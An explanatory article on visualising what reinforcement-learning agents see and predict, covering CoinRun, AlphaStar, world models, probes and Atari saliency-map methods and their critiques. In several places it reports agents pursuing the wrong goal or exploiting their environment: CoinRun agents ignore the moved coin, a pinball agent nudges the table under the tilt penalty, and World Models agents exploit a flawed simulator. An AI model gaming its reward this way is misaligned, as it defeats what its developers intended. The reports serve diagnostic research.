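# Visualising what a reinforcement-learning agent sees and predicts in a virtual environment

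## What an agent receives, holds in its network and predicts

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to earn more. Most current agents are neural networks, and their developers don't specify what the numbers inside the network should represent. An agent can therefore play a game well even when its developers can't tell which objects it reacts to or whether it makes any internal forecasts. Visualisation methods turn the network's inputs, internal numbers and predictions into images, such as a heat map over the screen or a predicted frame of the game one second ahead.

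Developers use pictures of what an agent sees and predicts to debug it. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of a shooting game. By watching the imitation, they found that some early agents had learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing, which worked only in the imitation. Other people want to use the pictures to explain an agent's play to spectators or users. The pictures may also help people check whether an agent earns its reward for the wrong reasons, which may not be clear from its score alone.

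### The loop of observation, action and reward

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only reward is a single coin at the far right. Between them are obstacles that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. A generator can produce as many new levels as training needs.

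At each step $t$ the environment gives the agent an observation $o_t$. In a common CoinRun set-up this is one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with two small squares in the top left corner whose shades encode the character's horizontal and vertical speed. From that image the network computes two outputs. The policy, $\pi(a \mid o_t)$, is a list of probabilities over the available actions, for example 0.7 for "jump right" and 0.1 for "do nothing". The value function, $V(o_t)$, is an estimate of the total discounted reward still to come:

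$$V(o_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, makes distant rewards count for less. Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999. If the coin is worth 1 and the agent is certain to reach it in 100 steps, the correct value is $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90. A perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps per level, so its value at the start should be between 0.95 and 0.61. A sudden fall in value partway through a level usually means that the estimated chance of dying has risen. After the software draws an action $a_t$ from the policy, the game advances one step and returns a reward and the next image. Researchers often call the policy the "actor" and the value function the "critic".

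### Three meanings of "what the agent sees"

"What an agent sees" can mean the data it receives from the environment, the information its network retains from that data, or the information that changes its actions. A picture of one of these is poor evidence about the other two.

The information an agent receives is the easiest to display because it is the observation itself. It can differ a good deal from what a person sees on a monitor. Shrinking the game image to 64 by 64 pixels removes detail, and the observation also excludes anything beyond the edge of the screen.

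An agent retains information in its latent state, a vector of numbers inside the network that summarises the observations so far. The network computes the latent state $z_t = \phi(h_t)$ from the history of observations and actions, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. The policy and value are then $\pi(a \mid z_t)$ and $V(z_t)$. Many CoinRun agents have no memory, so their latent state depends only on the current image and loses a circular saw as soon as an enemy passes in front of it. A recurrent network carries its previous latent state forward and can, in principle, keep track of the saw.

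How much a latent state has to retain depends on what the network must compute from it. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) sets out a hierarchy of requirements. The weakest, which is all that training on reward alone requires, is that two histories may share a latent state only if every action has the same best achievable return after both. Two CoinRun screens with different backdrops can meet this requirement and share a latent state, in which case the backdrop cannot be recovered from it. A stricter requirement is that the latent state and an action together suffice to predict the expected reward and the next latent state. A still stricter one is that they suffice to predict the next observation, which in a game with varied scenery means retaining the scenery as well. Each stricter requirement implies the weaker ones, but the reverse does not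 generally hold.

A belief state is a latent state that holds enough about the past to predict future observations. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) use the term this way in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, and *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder* (2018) similarly describes a code that contains all the information the agent has about the state of the world. For example, an agent that has turned away from a door has this kind of memory of the door if it can still predict how the door will look when it turns back. A memory that stored every past observation unprocessed would also fit this definition. Gregor and colleagues suspected something close to this in one of their own designs, where the information was probably present but hard to extract. They concluded that a useful belief state is a compact summary in an accessible form.

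Used information is whatever would alter the agent's behaviour if it changed. It can be much less than the delivered information, and the standard example is CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles competently on the way. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the value function gave much higher estimates near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. These tests indicate that the coin had little effect on the outputs, but they don't show whether the latent state still encoded it.

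The same experiment showed a mismatch between the agent's policy and its value function. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, but the policy moved the character through the wall and onwards all 114 times it got there. A heat map of this agent's value function would therefore have shown a different target from the one the agent moved towards.

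Scores alone don't show this clearly. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same failure, an agent trained in the standard way still picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%, because most of the coins lay along the agent's route. The failure also depends on the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level then found coins anywhere in it.

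### The AlphaStar display

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) announced an agent that had beaten the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 at the strategy game StarCraft II. It included an animation of the second game that showed, side by side, the raw observation going into the network, the network's internal activations, some of the actions the agent was considering (where to click, what to build) and the predicted outcome of the match. The animation also showed MaNa's own view of the game, which the agent could not see.

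The observation panel shows the information the environment sent to AlphaStar, which differed from what a player sees on screen. AlphaStar received a list of its own units and every visible enemy unit across the whole map, with their properties, and had no camera to move. The network never processed the graphics shown to a person watching the game. DeepMind later trained a second version that had to move a camera and received only on-screen information, so what an agent receives is a design choice even within one game.

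The activations show retained information, but only in raw form. A viewer can see from the flickering cells that numbers are changing inside the network, but cannot tell whether any of them represents, say, an army last seen two minutes ago. The action and outcome panels show outputs, which help a viewer follow the match. No panel shows which information the agent used. To find out whether a particular enemy unit mattered to a decision, one would have to remove it from the input and see whether the decision changed.

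MaNa's view lets the audience compare the agent's predicted outcome with information the agent didn't have. But DeepMind lists a "centralised value baseline" among the network's parts, and in multi-agent learning that phrase usually means a value estimate that draws on more than one player's information during training. If the outcome panel came from such a baseline, it would be weaker evidence of what the agent had worked out from its own observations.

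### What an agent may predict

Some agents predict future observations, either as images or as latent states that a second network can turn into images. They do this with a world model, a learned network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, written $\hat{P}(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$. Given a CoinRun screen and the action "jump", it should produce the screen with the character in the air. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts six kinds of object now called world models, including video generators that take no actions as input. The narrower, action-conditioned sense is the relevant one for an agent that has to choose between actions.

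Every agent with a value function also predicts reward, but only as a single number that does not specify how the reward will come about. A value-equivalent model predicts rewards and values several steps ahead, but need not predict what the screen will look like. Yu and colleagues define two models as equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they yield the same updates when one computes a state's value from the next reward and the next state's value. A value-equivalent model of CoinRun could omit the background clouds without affecting its predictions of rewards and values.

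Agents can also predict events. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the world model for their fireball game to output both the next latent state and the probability that the character dies in the next frame. AlphaStar's outcome prediction is similar but has a much longer horizon.

Finally, an agent may make no explicit predictions. A bare policy outputs only action probabilities. Its latent state might still contain something that works as a forecast, such as the square the agent is heading for, but a researcher has to search for it.

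A world model can predict many steps ahead by taking each prediction as its next input. In an open-loop rollout, the list of actions is fixed beforehand, for example "right, right, jump, right", and the model predicts the consequences with no further real observations. In a closed-loop rollout, a policy picks each action from the latest predicted state or frame, $a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{z}_k)$, so a predicted saw can make the agent jump. *PiL-World* (2026), which builds a world model for testing robot policies, makes the same distinction. Closed-loop rollouts are the harder test because one wrong frame can lead to a wrong action, and then to situations unlike any in the training data. Yu and colleagues observe that many models that seem strong in open loop degrade sharply in closed loop.

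### Instruments for reading a network

| Term | What it does | Notation | Example in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | A network that turns a latent state into something readable | $D(z_t)$ | Draws an image or a map of the level from the latent state |
| Reconstruction | The decoder's picture of an observation the agent has just received | $\hat{o}_t = D(z_t)$ | A blurred copy of the current screen, perhaps without the coin |
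| Probe | A small model, trained afterwards, that reads a known quantity from a frozen network | $g(z_t) \to \hat{s}_t$ | Estimates the distance to the nearest saw |
| Saliency map | A heat map of how strongly each part of the observation affects an output | e.g. $\lvert \partial V / \partial o_t \rvert$ | Bright pixels around an enemy |
| Attribution | Divides an output among the inputs or hidden features that contributed to it | shares $A_i$ of $V$ | +0.03 for a coin, −0.05 for a saw |
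| Intervention | A deliberate change to the input, latent state or weights, made to test a claim about cause | $z_t \to z_t'$ | Erases the coin from the image and compares the action probabilities |

How a decoder is trained matters because the training can change the latent state it decodes. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their decoder together with the network that compresses each frame, so learning to reconstruct the frame shaped the latent state. Gregor and colleagues trained theirs without passing gradients back into the agent, which makes it a kind of probe that outputs pictures.

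People can also read too much into a reconstruction. Ha and Schmidhuber decode their reconstructions from only the code for the current frame, but present them as showing the quality of the information the agent "actually sees". In their car-racing task, the policy also received the memory of a recurrent network. The agent averaged 632 points with the frame code alone and 906 with both, so the memory, which the reconstructions don't show, evidently improved the driving.

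### Correlation, intervention and ground truth

If a probe can recover the distance to the nearest saw from a CoinRun agent's latent state, the state and the distance are correlated. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the network may not use this information, since the probe is trained separately from the network. Belinkov cites an experiment in which probes could learn to read a property from a network even though researchers had made the property useless for the network's task. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. One check is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probe results purely as hypotheses to confirm with other methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care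 in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

An intervention can test whether the saw's distance affects the policy's actions. If it does, altering the latent state so that the probe's output changes from "far" to "near" should make a jump more likely, and an equally large change in a random direction should not.

The same distinction applies to world models, with the action as the variable to change. A model trained on recordings of a skilled CoinRun player who jumps before every saw could learn that the character always ends up above the saw, and ignore the action. Its forecasts would match the recordings, $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)$, but it might still show a jump when the action it is given is to keep running. An agent needs $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, do(a_t))$, where $do$ marks an action that someone sets from outside, whatever the player would have chosen.

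Checking against ground truth means comparing a readout or forecast with the actual state of the game. Simulators make this unusually easy because the program running the game holds the exact position of everything in it. Some errors can be spotted just by looking. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop rollouts in which the ball disappeared, among other errors.

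In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) combined these kinds of evidence in tasks small enough for exact answers. In one task, the agent chooses about half of the symbols in a stream of 0s and 1s, the rest are random, and a reward comes at the end only if the number of 1s is even. The hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, which the experimenter can compute at every step. Allchin compared the agent's reward with the best achievable, probed the network for the hidden state, and edited the activations along the direction the probe found to see whether the chosen action changed as expected from the task's rules. With a weak learning algorithm, the agent earned 0.66 of the best achievable reward, about the same as random play (0.67), and the probe did no better than chance. The network was capable of more, because one of the same type learned to output the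 hidden state perfectly when trained to do so.

In 103 further tasks of a related type, in which no symbol merges two states, agents failed the state probe in 86, and in most of those they also earned poor rewards. Agents occasionally earned high rewards despite failing the probe, but this was rare, so a high reward in these tasks is fair evidence, but not proof, that the agent has encoded the state.

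## Heat maps of the parts of the screen that affect a decision

A saliency map shows how much each pixel or small region of the observation affects one output of the network, usually the policy or the value function. The values are overlaid on the game as a transparent colour. Maps for the policy and the value function can highlight different objects in the same frame. Most of the research uses games for the Atari 2600, a late-1970s home console, because their simple graphics make it easy to tell which object a bright patch covers.

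### Gradients and blurred patches

The simplest map uses the gradient, $\partial y / \partial o_{t,p}$, the rate at which an output $y$ changes as pixel $p$ of the observation gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel, and its absolute value is the pixel's saliency. Gradient maps have an exact meaning, but they are often too speckled to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, attribute this to the fact that shifting every pixel along the gradient tends to produce an image that the game would never display. A researcher would rather know what happens if, say, the ball is harder to see. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients for several copies of the image with random noise added.

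Greydanus and colleagues blur one small region at a time and measure how far the outputs move. The blurred frame is

$$\Phi(o_t, i, j) = o_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(o_t) \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $A(o_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M_{ij}$ has values between 0 and 1, peaks at position $(i,j)$ and fades along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The result is the original frame, blurred around $(i,j)$. In Pong, blurring the ball obscures its exact position but still shows roughly where it is. A grey square would add an edge and a new colour, which the network might react to.

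The policy's score for that position is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \ell(o_{1:t}) - \ell(o'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the list of logits, the raw numbers (one per action) that the network converts into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a) = e^{\ell_a} / \sum_b e^{\ell_b}$. The sequence $o_{1:t}$ contains all the frames so far, and $o'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with a smudge in the newest frame only. The value function's score has the same form:

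$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(o_{1:t}) - V(o'_{1:t})\right)^2$$

The researchers repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which produces 256 smudged versions of each 80-by-80 image. They then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen and colour the policy's scores blue and the value function's red.

Suppose a Pong agent has two actions, "up" and "down", with logits 1.39 and 0, so it moves up with probability 0.80. Blurring the ball changes the logits to 0.41 and 0, which lowers the probability of "up" to 0.60. The ball's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits, $\tfrac12(0.98^2 + 0^2) = 0.48$. Blurring a piece of empty background changes the first logit only to 1.37, which gives a saliency of 0.0002, so the background stays dark. If blurring the displayed game score raises both logits by 1, the probabilities stay at 0.80 and 0.20, because softmax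 depends only on the differences between logits. Yet the saliency is $\tfrac12(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$, about twice that of the ball. A region can therefore be bright in a policy map even when blurring it doesn't change the policy.

Squaring also removes the direction of a change. If blurring an object lowers the value estimate from 0.9 to 0.5, $S_V$ is 0.08, the same as if the estimate had risen to 1.3. An object that could benefit the agent can therefore look the same on the heat map as one that threatens it.

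### Scores for one action, and shares of an output

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score that ignores uniform shifts. Their method, SARFA, works with Q-values. A Q-value, $Q(o,a)$, is an estimate of the total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its usual policy afterwards. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares with a softmax, and measures how much the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ falls when it hides or removes one feature:

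$$P(o,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(o,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(o,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(o,\hat a) - P(o',\hat a)$$

A second quantity registers whether the change also reshuffles the other actions. SARFA leaves out $\hat a$, rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ between the shares before and after. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ. The saliency is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity $K$, so it is low if either of them is low:

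$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

If the numbers in the Pong example were Q-values, blurring the ball would give $\Delta p = 0.20$. There is only one other action, so $K$ is 1 and the saliency is 0.33. Blurring the displayed score would give a saliency of 0. With a third action, $K$ can fall below 1. Suppose blurring changes the actions' shares from 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. $\Delta p$ is still 0.20, but $K$ falls to 0.67, which lowers the saliency only to 0.31. The penalty is mild here and becomes severe only when the ranking of the other actions changes drastically.

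The leading example in *Explain Your Move* is a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's own queen lowers the value of every available move by a similar amount, so older scoring methods highlight it even though it has no part in the trap. SARFA does not highlight it. Puri and colleagues also asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This measures agreement with human experts about what matters in the position, which may differ from what determines the program's move. Because SARFA hides one thing at a time, it cannot show that an empty square matters, and it can miss two pieces that matter only in combination.

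Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't hide anything. It divides the output itself among the pixels, which makes it a form of attribution. The computation starts at the output and works backwards, giving each unit a share of the relevance of the units it feeds into. If unit $i$ contributes $q_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, its relevance is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

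For example, if a hidden unit has relevance 0.6 and receives a contribution of 2 from a ball pixel and 1 from a brick pixel, the ball pixel gets 0.4 and the brick pixel 0.2. Each layer passes on all of its relevance, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. A common rule for $q_{ij}$ multiplies the unit's activation by the connection's weight and ignores negative products. LRP needs the network's weights, whereas blurring and SARFA need only its outputs. However, LRP is much quicker than running the network on hundreds of altered images.

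### Maps of Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues trained recurrent agents for 40 million frames per game and made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they had thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency map was bright on the agent's own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, including on the ball. After the kill shot, the map was bright only around the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against one fully predictable opponent.

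The ball may also stay dark because the network has a memory and the method blurs only the newest frame. If the memory already contains the ball's earlier positions, the network can infer where the ball is now, so blurring it in one frame changes the policy little, even if the ball is essential to the agent's play. To gauge the memory's influence, the researchers shrank the memory vector by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball touched the paddle, but they note that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

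In Space Invaders, the agent appeared to aim at particular aliens, but it could have been firing into dense groups of them. The policy map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and the value map highlighted the same alien shortly before the shot hit. Both maps were often bright in the area above the ship, where enemy fire arrives.

Strong Breakout agents usually dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, so the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The researchers expected the value map to be bright at likely tunnel locations from early in the game, but it was nearly dark at first. Twenty frames later, it became bright at the far left of the wall and stayed bright there for the next 70 frames.

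The maps also changed during training. The researchers saved a copy of each agent every ten million frames and ran all the copies on the same screens, taken from games played by the fully trained agent. Early Breakout maps had no clear focus. Later, the policy map focused on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. Half-trained Space Invaders agents seemed to spray bullets upwards, and their maps were bright on the shield in front of the ship. The maps of fully trained agents were bright on individual aliens and on the valuable ship that crosses the top of the screen. The Pong maps shifted only slightly, towards the ball.

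A different method gave a similar sequence for Breakout. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP on six training runs and compared the average relevance of an object's pixels with the average over the whole frame. The ball gained relevance first, then the paddle, and finally the corners where the agent digs its tunnels. In a pinball game, the flippers had no relevance to a well-trained agent. It scored without needing them, by nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch, gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty. Anyone can confirm this from a recording.

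Heat maps of weak agents were useful for debugging. Greydanus and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agents kept running into ghosts, and the maps showed that corridors affected the agents' decisions much more than ghosts did. This led the researchers to check the reward, which had no direct penalty for being caught.

All these readings are hard to check because nobody knows the network's true reasons, so the researchers built one case in which they did know. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents got random hint pixels. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but their maps clearly differed in all three games, and the hint pixels were bright in the maps of agents with useful hints. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* also reports a test of whether human viewers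 could tell the agents apart. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that the hint-pixel experiment is the only case in which the researchers verified a map, and that they had inserted the answer themselves. The experiment shows that blurring can reveal a strong, simple dependence on a few pixels, but the claims about aiming and kill shots are much more complicated.

### From a bright patch to an explanation

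A bright patch means that, at this step, altering these pixels in this way would change this output. A heat map cannot show what the agent takes an object to be. One published claim about the submarine game Seaquest was that the agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. The evidence was that the diver was bright in the map and the agent shot at it. But the diver would be just as bright if the network had a category for divers and had wrongly learned to shoot them, or if it fired at anything of about that size.

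A heat map doesn't show what the agent expects to happen either. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the value map highlights an alien "in anticipation of an upcoming reward". The value function does forecast reward, but the map shows only that the alien's pixels affect the forecast total, not whether the forecast depends on hitting the alien or on the alien's next shot missing the ship.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents based on such maps in 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed. In all 46, researchers took bright regions to be the agent's focus. In 40 they also explained its behaviour, and they tested only 3 with a further experiment. Eight of the claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about the memorised kill shot and the aiming, and none of these eight was tested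 further.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims about memoryless agents they had trained themselves. They first stated each claim in the same form: if certain objects are salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. To test each claim, they changed the game's state using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. ToyBox draws a proper screen for the altered state, unlike blurring, which produces images that the game would never draw.

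The first test concerned tunnels in Breakout. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the bright region should move with the tunnel when the whole brick pattern is shifted sideways. But the tunnel became less bright when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks also changed the pattern of brightness, even when the ball and paddle were mirrored with them. The general claim that the agent aims at tunnels therefore fails for this agent. A narrower claim could still be true, for example that it aims at a particular part of the wall where it usually digs. In that case, the map was accurate but had been interpreted too broadly.

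The researchers next tested a claim about Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent might use the score to keep track of where it was in a memorised route. The researchers reset the score to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less, often because it died early, and the loss varied with the kind of change. The brightness of the score hardly varied. For maps that mask whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but they gave almost no indication of which changes to it would reduce the agent's reward.

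The last claim was that enemies in Amidar are brighter when they are close, which would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, maps that mask whole objects showed no consistent relation between brightness and distance. In blur maps, closer enemies were modestly brighter, with correlations between brightness and distance of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, four of those correlations became statistically indistinguishable from zero and the fifth shrank to −0.13. This means that close enemies were brighter in ordinary play mostly because of something other than their distance. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with other experiments.

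### Automatic tests of the maps

When a claim based on a map fails, either the map or the person's reading of it could be wrong. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) raise this objection to the work of Atrey and colleagues in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, and their own test doesn't rely on human interpretation. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders with DQN, a learning algorithm whose network outputs one Q-value per action. On 1,000 states from each game, they compared five methods that hide parts of the image. Two were blurring and SARFA. A third, occlusion, covers small squares with a single colour and records the chosen action's Q-value. The other two, RISE and LIME, are general-purpose methods that hide many random combinations of regions and estimate each region's effect from the results.

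In their first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, working backwards from the output layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change a great deal. Most did, but the blur maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer determines which action has the highest Q-value. Huber and colleagues then varied the method to find the cause. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, rather than the total change across all actions, made the maps depend strongly on the output layer. This supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues that a score over all actions is not specific to the one the agent takes.

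The second test measures whether the bright pixels matter most to the output. It starts from an image of pure black or random noise and restores the original pixels 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with the brightest in the map. If the map is faithful, the output should rise quickly, so the area under its curve should be large. The researchers tracked two outputs. One is the chosen action's Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is. The other is the advantage, which reflects how much better the chosen action is than the average one:

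$$A(o,a) = Q(o,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} Q(o,b)$$

The table gives average areas for Ms. Pac-Man. The two outputs have different scales, so comparisons make sense only within a column.

| Map | Q-value, black start | Advantage, black start | Q-value, noise start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
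| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| Blurring, all actions | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurring | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Occlusion does best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but only if the way of hiding pixels suits the test. Black squares score 3.08 when the test starts from black but fall below a random map when it starts from noise, and grey squares show the opposite pattern. Blurring was meant to avoid this dependence on colour but does not. Scores also vary widely between states, with a standard deviation of 3.2 around the average of 3.08. In Breakout, however, LIME did best on most measures. The researchers tuned each method's settings on the same kind of test, so the results show the methods at their best.

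The failure may be partly due to the test. A half-restored frame is unlike anything the agent saw in training, and some agents gave a higher value to the fully hidden image than to the real one. Even so, the results suggest that which pixels matter most depends on the output being examined and on what replaces the pixels. Black is a natural replacement in Ms. Pac-Man because the background is black, so a black patch deletes what it covers.

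The difference between the two outputs may also help explain the bright score in Amidar. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers examined did. The score partly reflects how the game is going, so it is useful for estimating value, but under the rules it has no bearing on which direction to choose. This can't fully explain the Amidar result, because that agent's policy did react to changes in the score.

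### Saliency summed by object

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) accept much of this criticism and use the maps differently. They add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average the total over a fixed set of 50 images rather than interpreting single frames. They follow these totals through training, compare agents trained under different conditions, and test whether the differences predict behaviour. They call an object's total its "attention", but the term doesn't refer to any attention mechanism in the network.

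Their main version uses LRP in two steps. The first finds the units in the last hidden layer that together account for 90% of the output's relevance, and the second traces each of those units back to the pixels. The total for object $k$ is

$$h(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{n \in S} R_n(x) \sum_{p \in P_k} R^{(n)}_p(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $S$ the set of selected units, $R_n$ the relevance of unit $n$, $P_k$ the object's pixels, and $R^{(n)}_p$ the share of unit $n$ that comes from pixel $p$. In agents with a separate policy and value output, both outputs use this hidden layer. The total therefore doesn't separate an object's effect on the choice of action from its effect on the value estimate, which is the distinction that mattered so much in the tests by Huber and colleagues.

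Beylier and colleagues compared four learning algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents for each combination. A2C and PPO learn only from recent experience, while DQN and its variant QR-DQN store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. In Breakout, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle in all the agents, before their play had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed around 20% in A2C and PPO agents. To find out whether this affected behaviour, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at times during training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had little effect on any of the agents.

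This is much stronger evidence than a single map, because the totals suggested a weakness and changing the game confirmed it. To investigate the cause, the researchers trained DQN agents with smaller replay buffers. The bricks' share fell from about 60% towards 25%, and the agents coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably only part of the explanation.

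A second set of experiments varied the reward in a custom version of Pong. In the first variant, a second ball earned nothing. In the second, the agent gained a point for hitting the extra ball and lost one for missing it. Agents in the first variant had more saliency on the ordinary ball, and those in the second had more on the extra ball. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher total saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents in the first variant still had some saliency on the unrewarded ball and sometimes went for it. The researchers could not have detected this from reward alone, because hitting that ball did not directly reduce the reward.

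The method still has some of the weaknesses of the saliency maps it uses. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, the ball's total saliency rose even in an untrained network, so a large object can score highly simply because it covers more pixels. This affects rankings of objects within one agent, but not comparisons of different agents on the same images. The results also depend on the saliency method. With gradients, SmoothGrad or blurring, more than 60% of the saliency in custom Pong fell on the background, and SmoothGrad exaggerated the bricks' share for A2C and PPO agents in Breakout. However, all four methods showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied strongly on the bricks.

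The third set of experiments used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, controlled by a PPO agent that received images and proprioception (data about the arm's joints and muscles). In one task, the agent moved a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. The saliency of proprioception rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and the saliency of vision rose once the reward depended on parking the car. In another task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The buttons never moved, and most of the saliency was on proprioception. The researchers suspected that the agent read the colour from the display and then reached for a memorised position.

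They tested this by training ten more agents with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random. These agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009), although a repeat with gradient maps was inconclusive. They also scored far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons, so the comparison is between agents that had mastered their task and agents that mostly had not. Moving the buttons after training would test the memorised reach more directly, by showing whether the fixed-button agents still press the old locations.

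## Which objects an agent detects, and scenes generated to test it

Researchers find out which objects a network tells apart by looking at its hidden layers, where one unit may respond to saws and little else. A pixel heat map can mark a saw as important, but it doesn't show whether the network has a category for saws. In the most detailed study of this kind, a team of interpretability researchers in 2020 trained an agent on about 2 billion steps of the game CoinRun and built an interface that colours in the objects its network detects. They then edited the network to check what the interface showed.

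The agent has no memory, so each picture needs to cover only one frame. Because the coin is the only reward, the agent's value estimate is roughly the probability that it will finish the level. The team gave the network five convolutional layers instead of the twelve in a common design. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image. With fewer layers, the units that respond to whole objects were concentrated in the third layer, which has 32 channels. Each channel responds to a different pattern, at every position on a grid over the screen.

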